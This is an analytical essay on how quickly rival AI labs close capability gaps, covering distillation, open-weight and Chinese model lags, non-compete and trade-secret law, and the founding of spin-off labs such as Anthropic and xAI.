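Although Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, the company then took 165 days to pass o1-mini's score on the capabilities index, while DeepSeek took 130. Anthropic may have cared less about the kinds of problem that o1 was good at, since it was turning Claude into a coding tool at the time. But DeepSeek moved fast without a group of former OpenAI researchers, which is some evidence against the turnover view.

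### Distillation

A rival can also copy a stronger model's behaviour by distillation, training its own model on the stronger model's answers to many questions. It can also use the stronger model to judge its own model's answers. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) counts this as distillation too. Either way, the rival gets good training data without having to discover how the other lab trained its model.

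On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an "industrial scale". The agencies said this had been going on since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). Their advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

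China's foreign ministry replied the next day that these were "unfounded accusations or smears" and that the country's progress came from its own technological strength. The commerce ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended the practice. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, the ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

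The two governments disagree about whether distillation is legitimate, and nobody outside the companies knows how much it helps. As scaling01 points out, some of the Chinese labs' progress surely comes from distillation, but they would also be catching up for other reasons. Following is easier than leading, and labs can tune their models to popular benchmarks. Better evidence may come soon. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If it does, distillation probably mattered, although its effect will be hard to separate from that of the chip shortage.

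Distillation also has limits. It cannot start until the stronger model is available to use, and a lab that relied on it alone would struggle to pass the model it was copying. It may also transfer some skills less well than others. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 gained full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might be the reason. American companies' safeguards block much of this work in the public versions of their models, so a lab copying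 those models would see few good examples of it.

### Chinese and open-weight models as a test

If leads were short mainly because researchers moved between the leading labs, a lab that hired few of those researchers should keep falling further behind. Chinese labs come closest to fitting this description, because they hire far fewer people from the leading American labs than those labs hire from each other. Some also began locally. For example, researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail largely measure how far Chinese labs trail.

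Epoch AI has estimated both lags, and scaling01 used Epoch's index to place Kimi K3. CAISI ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index to find when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score.

| Models | Measure | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight, 2023 to October 2025 | Capabilities index | 3.5 months |
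| Best open-weight, January to May 2026 | Capabilities index | 4 months |
| Best Chinese, 2023 to 2025 | Capabilities index | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Capabilities index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 64 days |

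Chinese labs have clearly not fallen steadily behind. They took 14 months to pass GPT-4, and since then the lag has usually been well under a year. It is less clear that they are catching up. Epoch AI's estimate of a 3.5-month lag for open-weight models has a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the later figure of four months is not good evidence that the lag has changed. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would raise the lag from four months to six.

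The choice of benchmark matters even more. Kimi K3 lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's main index, which heavily weights coding and agents, but scaling01 put the lag at about five months on the broader capabilities index. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Claude Fable 5 at building web pages, a week before the governments' testers found it far behind at hacking. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index had declared the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed" that April.

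The longer estimates are probably more accurate. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot tune them for, and CAISI's eight-month estimate comes from tests that included two private benchmarks. American labs also hold models back before release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later, so a lag measured from release dates leaves out seven months of OpenAI's head start.

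Access to American researchers does not seem to guarantee a shorter lag, either. Amazon, which runs the world's largest cloud-computing business and recruits from the same pool as the leading labs, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Ergo was 175 days behind by Raschka's measure, compared with 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release. This is only one comparison, and Amazon may not have been trying to match the frontier.

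The time rivals took to match GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how much hiring might still add. Google passed its score on the capabilities index after 103 days, while Chinese labs took 256. If the Chinese labs had learned nothing from people who had worked in America, hiring could explain at most the five-month difference, and some of that would be due to their shortage of chips. But they have learned from such people. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University and worked on language models with Google researchers. Departures may also help Chinese labs indirectly, by keeping several American labs close in capability and so leaving more strong models to copy.

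Short lags among followers are also weak evidence of how a lab takes the lead. A lab can stay a few months behind by copying what the leader has released, but to get ahead it needs ideas that are not yet in any released model. It can develop those ideas itself or hire people who have seen what the leader is working on.

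## The view that a lab can keep its knowledge in

Rivals usually need someone who worked on a lab's unreleased research to learn about it. The leading lab might be able to keep most of this knowledge from reaching them. Leads may have been short only because no lab has tried very hard to keep its secrets. If so, the record since 2023 is weak evidence of how long a lead would last at a lab that did try.

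Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, with almost no background checks and almost no effort to limit employees to the information their own work required. He said that to steal a secret, one could "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". But he thought labs could defend their secrets. Many employees need to know the general idea behind a breakthrough, but probably only dozens at any one lab need the details of how to make it work, and a lab can vet and monitor that many people.

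Aschenbrenner also estimated what secrecy would be worth. He assumed that better algorithms make training about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year. On that assumption, being $t$ years ahead in algorithms is like having

$$10^{0.5t}$$

times as much compute. Two years would be worth 10 times the compute and four years 100 times, which is the range he gave for American labs that kept their secrets from China. He compared this with export controls on chips, which he thought raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold.

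The same formula gives much smaller numbers for the leads that labs have had. A seven-month lead, which matches the average Chinese lag, would be worth about as much as doubling a lab's compute, and a seven-week lead about as much as increasing it by 17 percent. So his case for secrecy depends on leads becoming much longer than they have been.

His main worry was Chinese espionage, including the theft of model weights, and not hiring between American labs, which is legal. He thought defending against a determined state would require measures such as "substantially reduced freedoms to leave", and he said such security would need the government's help.

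### The comparison with trading firms

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that a private company can keep its secrets comes from quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to decide what to buy and sell. Several people told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet these firms stay profitable. The comparison is good in some ways, since a training method can also be easy to explain, and trading firms hire many of the same mathematicians and programmers.

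Even these trading firms lose secrets, though. Jane Street, the firm Aschenbrenner used as his example, sued the hedge fund Millennium and two of its own former traders in April 2024, two months before his essays appeared. It alleged that they had taken a strategy for trading Indian options that had earned Jane Street about \$1 billion the year before. The firms settled that December. There is also a selection effect, because a trading firm that lost all its secrets would stop making money and nobody would cite it.

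Trading firms have some advantages in keeping secrets that AI labs lack. They never have to show anyone their product, whereas a lab sells access to its model, so rivals can see that something worked and train on the model's outputs. Many trading firms are in New York, Chicago or London, where they can require people who leave to stay out of the industry for months. And a trading strategy earns less as more firms use it, so a trader who passes one on destroys part of its value, while a better training method works just as well for the second lab as for the first.

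### Whether the labs have diverged

Aschenbrenner predicted "far more divergence" between labs and between countries. He argued that researchers had published nearly everything until a few years earlier, so any company with enough money could build a fairly good model. Because the leading labs had since stopped publishing their advances, he expected a few American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked immediately.

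The public record is evidence against this view. The leading American labs' Arena ratings have converged since 2023, the lab in first place on the capabilities index keeps changing, and Chinese labs have stayed not far behind.

It's hard to say what this failure shows, because the prediction was conditional. The labs would have stayed close if they had valuable secrets that leaked, but also if the secrets were never worth much or if each lab made the same discoveries itself.

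Reasoning models are the closest thing to a test of this view. Aschenbrenner expected the next breakthroughs to come partly from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Three months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained this way, and DeepSeek surpassed o1-mini little more than four months after that. Other labs were already publishing related research, so a good part of what made o1 work was never secret, and DeepSeek's speed is not clear evidence that a valuable secret got out.

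A gap between the labs may also be opening without anyone outside noticing. METR measured the progress of unreleased models only at Anthropic, and the other labs may be improving more slowly.

### Contracts

A non-compete is the obvious way to stop researchers from taking knowledge to a rival, but most of the leading American labs are in California, where section 16600 of the business code has made non-competes void since 1872. The main exception covers people who sell a business, so a company that buys a start-up can restrict the owners who sold it, but not a researcher it merely hired.

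Amendments that took effect in January 2024 made the ban harder to avoid. Courts must now read section 16600 broadly and void any employment non-compete that falls outside the exceptions, "no matter how narrowly tailored" (quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, *Trade Secrets 2026*). Employers may not put such a term in a contract or try to enforce one that a worker signed in another state, and workers can sue them if they do. Under California law, then, a lab cannot hire researchers in Texas, have them sign a non-compete, and enforce it after they move to San Francisco.

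Since 1 January 2026 California has also banned most "stay-or-pay" terms, which make workers owe money if they leave. The ban, in section 16608, covers only contracts signed from that date. One exception lets an employer reclaim part of a signing bonus from someone who leaves within two years. Nathan and colleagues think the ban may lead to more trade-secret suits, because employers have lost another way to keep people from leaving.

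Labs can't legally agree not to recruit each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements in the 2000s, and in 2015 they paid \$415 million to settle employees' claims.

Employers have more power in Britain, where courts will enforce a non-compete that protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in length and scope. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using non-competes to keep some of its British staff from joining rivals for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and was paying them in the meantime, a form of garden leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone from DeepMind contacted him every week in despair, asking how to escape.

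At 14 points a year, the best score rises by 7 points in six months, which is more than GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over its nearest released rival in April 2026. A researcher who waits six months to join a new employer will therefore bring details of methods that the employer may already have matched. Their judgement about which experiments to run should go out of date more slowly.

We can't tell from DeepMind's experience whether garden leave protects a lead, because by September 2026 Google had held first place on the capabilities index for a total of only 39 days. Garden leave didn't stop people from leaving. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The policy is also expensive, since the lab pays skilled people to do nothing, and it may put off candidates who have heard about it.

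### What non-competes do to mobility

The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that California's ban on non-compete agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the cluster of technology companies around Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced these agreements, while engineers in California could take what they knew to a competitor or a start-up. This movement hurt individual companies but helped the region.

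Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested whether Californians changed jobs more often, using a national survey that asks people each month whether they still have the same employer. Among college-educated men in the computer industry, those in Silicon Valley moved more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The rate was similar in other Californian computer clusters, so Silicon Valley's culture can't be the only explanation. California law can't fully explain the difference either, because Californians in other industries moved no more than anyone else.

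Better evidence of cause and effect comes from Michigan, which repealed its ban on non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track inventors between employers, and compared Michigan with states that kept their bans. Inventors in Michigan became about 8 percent less likely to change jobs. The effect was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many frontier researchers do.

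An 8 percent fall in departures would do little to keep a lab's knowledge from reaching rivals. If a hundred researchers would otherwise have left, 92 still would, and a rival may need only a few of them. However, the 8 percent is an average that includes inventors who had no non-compete and moves to companies that weren't competitors, so non-competes could reduce moves between direct rivals by much more.

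Non-competes also seem to discourage start-ups. In *Noncompete Covenants* (2011), Samila and Sorenson found that extra venture capital led to more new companies and more patents in states that restricted non-competes than in states that enforced them. This is relevant to spin-off labs because their founders need investors who believe a former employer can't shut the lab down.

Some legal scholars reject much of this account. They argue that California's ban had important exceptions during Silicon Valley's rise, and that companies could get a similar effect by deferring pay or suing people who left. Engineers around Boston also changed jobs and founded spin-offs, and the personal computer may explain Silicon Valley's success better than contract law does. The scholars also consider the statistical studies weak and point out that a company may spend less on research and training if its staff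 can take the results to a competitor.

Most of this dispute is about whether free movement is good for innovation. But a lab could gain from a non-compete even if the industry lost, and only the lab's gain matters for the length of its lead. The Michigan study suggests that enforceable non-competes would keep somewhat more knowledge inside the leading labs. Californian labs cannot find out how much more unless state law changes or they move.

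### What an employee may take to a new job

Trade-secret law still applies where non-competes are unenforceable. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. People who change jobs may use their general knowledge, skill and experience, but not a former employer's confidential information, as the law firm Procopio explains in *California's Ban on Non-Competes Is Reshaping Competition Through Trade Secret Litigation*.

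The line between a skill and a trade secret is hard to draw in AI research. The ability to recognise early that a training run is going wrong is a skill. The exact mix of data that fixed the last bad run is probably a trade secret, even if a researcher memorised it and took no files. Knowing that a method failed can also be a trade secret, since discovering it may have cost millions of dollars. But a researcher who uses that knowledge at a new lab does so by not proposing the experiment, which leaves nothing for the old lab to detect.

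In some states, a doctrine called inevitable disclosure lets a judge keep someone out of a job they could hardly do without using their old employer's secrets. California rejects the doctrine, according to Mondaq's commentary on a suit by Elon Musk's xAI. An employer there has to show that someone took or used a secret, or is threatening to.

xAI found out how hard this is. It complained that eight engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and that two of them, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code and other confidential material. In August xAI sued Li, and the judge, Rita Lin, temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI sued OpenAI itself in September. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI answered that xAI had not even alleged that OpenAI acquired, used or knew about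 the secrets.

Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026 but let xAI try again. NC Lawyers Weekly (2026) quoted her as finding that "allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent". xAI alleged that one employee took source code about a month before starting at OpenAI, but not that the employee used it there. According to Nathan and colleagues, Lin reasoned that possessing a secret is not enough for misappropriation, because otherwise any company that unknowingly hired someone with stolen files could be liable.

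xAI's second complaint focused on Li, who it said had disclosed secrets while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this one in June, and xAI may not refile it, as Konduparty (2026) reported. Lin held that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Interviewers therefore have a good deal of room to ask candidates what they have been doing.

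If the suit had gone ahead, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used what it allegedly took. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden expected this to be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A company that suspects a rival of copying a phone part can take the phone apart and check, but nobody can tell which methods produced a finished AI model by inspecting the huge set of numbers it consists of.

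### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple has got further with its own suit, although the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the case is about consumer devices, not AI models. On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, the engineer Chang Liu and OpenAI's hardware chief, Tang Tan, who had spent 24 years at Apple. It accuses all four of misusing its trade secrets, and Liu and Tan of breach of contract as well. Apple alleges a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI's hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI and both men deny wrongdoing.

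Hundreds of people have left Apple for OpenAI. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that this is legal, but that OpenAI would have a problem if those employees took confidential documents and it was using them. Apple's lawyer similarly told the court that Apple was concerned about only a few of the roughly 400 people who had left.

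At that hearing, on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar former Apple employees at OpenAI from using Apple's information, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). He was less keen on Apple's request to inspect every device and system containing its secrets, which he called a "huge ask". The same month, OpenAI agreed to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices and not to use the disputed secrets (Levytam, 2026). Apple has since said that OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's information, as quoted in *OpenAI Countersues Apple* (Tsai, 2026).

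OpenAI countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of getting OpenAI's secrets from an employee who left Apple for OpenAI and returned after six months. OpenAI had earlier said that the employee sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts, and Apple had replied that it found no such information. OpenAI also called Apple's employment practices "a trap". It says Apple encourages staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, so they still have Apple's files when they quit and Apple can accuse almost anyone who leaves of theft. The trial on Apple's claims is due to start on 19 July 2027, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

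That is more than a year after Apple sued, a wait over seven times as long as the median lead since GPT-4. Other cases have been as slow. Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022, and the two companies reached an agreement only in 2024. Under its terms, investigators would examine Rivos's systems and deal with any Apple information they found (Claims Journal, 2024). Google's self-driving car business, Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017 over files that an engineer had allegedly taken, and settled a year later for about \$245 million in Uber shares. An injunction can come sooner, but even Apple waited three months for the October hearing.

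So a lawsuit is unlikely to save a lead once the knowledge behind it has leaked, and is mainly useful as a threat. The threat works partly by making hiring companies careful. Procopio advises employers to tell new staff in writing not to bring confidential information, to train managers not to ask for it, and to restrict USB drives. People who take files also risk prosecution. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Aschenbrenner had cited his arrest as a sign of how bad security was. All these measures are better at stopping people from taking documents than from using what they remember.

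### Paying people to stay

Labs might be able to keep researchers by paying them more, even if the law can't stop them from leaving. Pakes and Nitzan showed that an employer can usually afford to pay a scientist enough to stay, and the labs have tried this. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving special bonuses to about a thousand researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. The largest were worth millions of dollars, and OpenAI was to pay them out over two years.

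Spreading payments out gives people a reason to stay, but rivals can compensate them for what they give up, and are more likely to do so for the people they want most. Suppose a researcher has \$8 million in shares that become theirs in equal parts over four years. Leaving after one year means losing \$6 million. Having to replace that sum would put off most employers, but not one willing to pay \$100 million for what the researcher knows.

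When Meta was making very large job offers in the summer of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would not match them person by person. He thought it would be unfair to pay someone many times more than an equally good colleague just because Meta had picked them. Amodei also said that Meta had hired fewer people from Anthropic than from other labs. If so, belief in a lab's mission can keep people from leaving for much higher pay, though Anthropic's quickly rising shares must have helped.

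Labs have limited freedom to threaten their staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms within days, after an outcry that included its own employees. The terms were more about criticism than technical secrets, but a lab that used the same threat to stop people from joining rivals could expect a similar reaction, and would probably be sued if it did so in California.

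### Siloing

A lab can also limit how much each person knows, so that it loses less when someone leaves. Aschenbrenner exaggerated when he wrote that labs did almost none of this. In August 2023 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic limited knowledge of each "compute multiplier", its name for an algorithmic secret that makes training more efficient, to the people who needed it. He said that very few people could leak all of these secrets, although more could leak one. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had similarly required staff to check that colleagues were part of the o1 project before discussing it in the office.

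Some rough arithmetic shows what siloing might achieve. If each of $n$ people who know a secret has a probability $p$ of leaving in some period, the chance that at least one leaves is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose 5 percent of researchers leave each year, so each has about a 0.7 percent chance of leaving in any seven weeks. If a thousand people know the secret, at least one will almost certainly leave in that time. If only thirty know it, the chance that at least one leaves is 18 percent over seven weeks and 79 percent over a full year.

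By this calculation, siloing could plausibly protect a secret for months but not for years. The estimate is too pessimistic in that not everyone who leaves joins a rival or says anything useful there, but too optimistic in that colleagues often leave together and the general idea behind a secret will spread much more widely than its details. A leading model also depends on many secrets. If ten of them were each known to a different group of thirty people, the chance of losing at least one within seven weeks would be 87 percent, but a rival that learned one would still lack the other nine.

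Siloing slows research, because people can't build on results they haven't heard about and may repeat experiments that have already failed. Aschenbrenner argued that America would do better to work at, say, 90 percent of full speed and keep its lead than to work at full speed and have everything stolen.

For a single lab the trade looks worse. Losing 10 percent of a year's progress sets the lab back about five weeks, which would use up most of a seven-week lead if its rivals didn't slow down too. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons. It may be why labs silo a few of their best ideas and leave the rest open. Nobody outside the labs knows how much progress is actually lost, and it could be well above or below 10 percent.

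The Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner's model for guarding a dangerous technology, faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted the research strictly compartmentalized, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos be able to discuss each other's work. They built a bomb in little over two years. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed its design to the Soviet Union despite military guards and censored mail, measures no AI lab could impose on its staff.

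### Limits on publication

Publication is the easiest channel to close, and closing it sometimes makes a difference. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements suggesting that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists got their own measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back some sensitive work on generative AI for six months. That is nearly twice the 98 days o1 spent in first place, so the delay could keep a method secret for as long as the method gave a lead. But the delay only works if nobody who knows the method leaves during those six months, and Luke Sernau complained in the leaked Google memo that such people were leaving all the time.

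A lab that restricts publication may also cause more of its researchers to leave. Many scientists value publishing enough to accept lower pay for it. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists had received and found that jobs which let them take part in open science tended to pay less. A lab that stops its researchers from publishing might therefore have to pay them more to make up for it.

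DeepMind's retention worsened around this time. According to the data firm Zeki, the lab hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the spring of 2023, but only two by the summer of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) that retention had worsened as the lab tightened its publication rules, and that his researchers thought the rules might have made the lab less attractive.

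They may well have, but other things were changing too. The current and former employees Nolan interviewed blamed cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. DeepMind had also moved people from open-ended science to improving its Gemini models. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab were suddenly building products for Google.

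OpenAI and Anthropic were growing much faster over the same period, though they also kept most of their training methods secret. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size, for example. Secrecy evidently doesn't deter researchers when a lab is doing well and they know the terms before they join. If DeepMind made a mistake, it was probably imposing secrecy on people who had joined to publish, at a time when its rivals had more to offer them.

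## Whether teams that left have reached the frontier

Many researchers who left the leading labs have founded their own. Of these spin-off labs, only Anthropic has clearly overtaken the lab its founders came from. xAI and Mistral got close for a time, and most of the others are less than three years old.

### How Anthropic caught up with OpenAI

Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, OpenAI's best model at the time. Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was OpenAI's vice president of research until he left in December 2020. Tom Brown and Ben Mann, two of the GPT-3 paper's four lead authors, joined him at Anthropic. His sister Daniela Amodei, who ran safety and policy at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who studied what goes on inside trained models, also joined.

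Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, also among the founders, had led OpenAI's research on how much a model improves with scale. Their 2020 paper found that

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and $C$ is the compute used to train it. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. That sounds like a poor return, but it had held over many orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 showed that a model with a lower loss could do tasks nobody had trained it for.

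Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that, while at OpenAI, he and his colleagues had come to believe that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not make them safe. On Lex Fridman's podcast the next year, he denied that he had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, and said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision. Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), adds that the group had come to distrust the chief executive, Sam Altman. The group left over the kind of disagreement that Klepper and Thompson found behind many earlier spin-offs, so no rival had to outbid OpenAI for them.

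Anthropic raised \$124 million in May 2021 and \$580 million in April 2022, most of the latter from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business. Google and others added about \$750 million in early 2023. That autumn, Amazon agreed to invest up to \$4 billion and Google up to \$2 billion, and both also sold Anthropic computing power.

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared speeding up a race. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 at about the same time. Both companies released their models on 14 March 2023, and Claude was weaker. GPT-4 led it by about 50 points in the Arena that May, which means voters would prefer GPT-4 about 57 percent of the time.

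Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched the leading model in March 2024, a little over three years after the company was founded. The two models were effectively tied on the capabilities index and two points apart in the Arena. Anthropic led for a total of about four months in 2024, then did not lead again until June 2026, more than five years after its founding. In November 2026, its Claude Fable 5.2 led both the capabilities index and the Artificial Analysis index.

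### What the founders brought and what money bought

Anthropic's founders left more than a year before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so they can't have taken its secrets with them, though later recruits may have brought some. The founders' departure mattered because it created a lasting competitor, which was in place to end the lead OpenAI later gained with GPT-4.

Much of what they did take was already in print. OpenAI had published the scaling formula, the design of GPT-3 and early research on training models with human feedback, which Anthropic went on to use for Claude. Meta's experience gives some idea of how useful the papers were without the people. In May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper, Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to match GPT-3. Hardware failures forced Meta's engineers to restart the training run by hand at least 35 times, and they kept having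 to adjust the settings when training became unstable. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a model with 52 billion parameters, a bit under a third of GPT-3's size, in its first year and on its first \$124 million. Experience probably saved Anthropic some trouble, although Meta had also started late.

However, the founders still needed compute as well as experience. GPT-4 took about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3. Under the founders' own formula, such an increase should lower the loss by 19 percent, and there is no way to get the same reduction with less compute. In the spring of 2023, Anthropic told investors that it would need \$1 billion over the next 18 months, according to a pitch obtained by TechCrunch. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus eleven months later, after the Amazon and Google deals.

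The pitch also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Anthropic passed OpenAI, which had led for most of that period, but by then Anthropic was one of the companies the prediction covered. No lab younger than Anthropic had ranked first on the capabilities index by September 2026.

The founders' knowledge seems to have mattered most in the first two years, and money after that. The two are hard to separate because investors were paying for the founders' record. Someone who had only read the GPT-3 paper could not have raised \$124 million to repeat the work. If this is right, the most valuable thing departing researchers have may be their credibility with investors, and secrecy rules cannot stop them from taking it with them.

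### The labs that followed

The next table compares Anthropic with eight later labs. The sums are publicly reported totals as of the dates given, and some include debt or money that investors had promised but not yet provided.

| Lab | Founded | Founders came from | Money raised | Most competitive model | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early 2021 | OpenAI | Over \$7 billion when it reached parity | Claude Fable 5.2 | First in November 2026 |
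| xAI | March 2023 | Google DeepMind, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and others | Over \$40 billion by January 2026 | Grok 4 | Near the frontier; merged with SpaceX |
| Mistral | April 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | About €2.8 billion by September 2025 | Mistral Large 2 | Behind the frontier since late 2024 |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Google DeepMind | About \$2.1 billion by October 2025 | None near the frontier | Working on open-weight models |
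| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI and others | About \$3 billion by April 2025 | None by January 2026 | Research only |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | OpenAI, Meta | \$2 billion in July 2025, more since | Inkling 2 Small | Among the best open-weight labs outside China |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | Google DeepMind | \$1.1 billion in April 2026 | None | Research on reinforcement learning |
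| AMI | Late 2025 | Meta | About \$1 billion in March 2026 | None near the frontier | Research on world models |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Google | Undisclosed | None | Just started |

Most of these labs have raised more than the roughly \$1.5 billion that Anthropic had before its deal with Amazon, so money is clearly not enough to reach the frontier. But the table includes both labs that tried to match the best language models and fell short and labs that never tried. It also includes labs that have had three years and one that has had four months.

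### xAI and Mistral

xAI shows how far a lab can get with a great deal of compute and a team from many places. Elon Musk founded it with 11 others, most of whom had worked at one of the big labs. They had experience of large models, but they had not trained one together. Musk's main contribution was buying chips quickly. xAI filled its first data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia processors and had it running in 122 days, by its own account.

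The late-2024 version of Grok-2 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the capabilities index less than two years after xAI began. Anthropic had taken longer to reach GPT-4's level. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 fell slightly short of GPT-5, despite probably using far more compute. Compute seems to have brought xAI close, while something else, perhaps better methods, kept OpenAI ahead.

Six of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus*. Two of them, Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, and Tony Wu, who had led the reasoning team, left within a day of each other. Others had gone to OpenAI or started an investment firm, and one left for health reasons. Nolan noted reports of tension over the pace of development but said the exact reasons for the departures were unclear. xAI had just merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which could help pay for its chips.

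The departures did not make xAI collapse. It still ranked second in the Arena in March 2026. But that is weak evidence that the founders were dispensable, because a model released in March reflects decisions made many months earlier.

Mistral got nearly as close as xAI with far less money. Two of its founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had worked on Meta's Llama models, and the third, Arthur Mensch, had co-written DeepMind's paper on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. None of them came from OpenAI, the leading lab at the time. Mistral had raised about €1.1 billion by the time it released Mistral Large 2 in July 2024, and a version from later that year scored within about a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its progress seems to have come more from published research and adequate compute than from knowledge leaked from OpenAI.

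Mistral and xAI were lucky to be catching up while the frontier was moving slowly. The top score on the capabilities index rose by only about four points between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the time both labs had matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning models had more than doubled the pace of improvement, and Mistral has not been close to the top score since. A team that leaves a leading lab today with the same skills and money would find it much harder to catch up.

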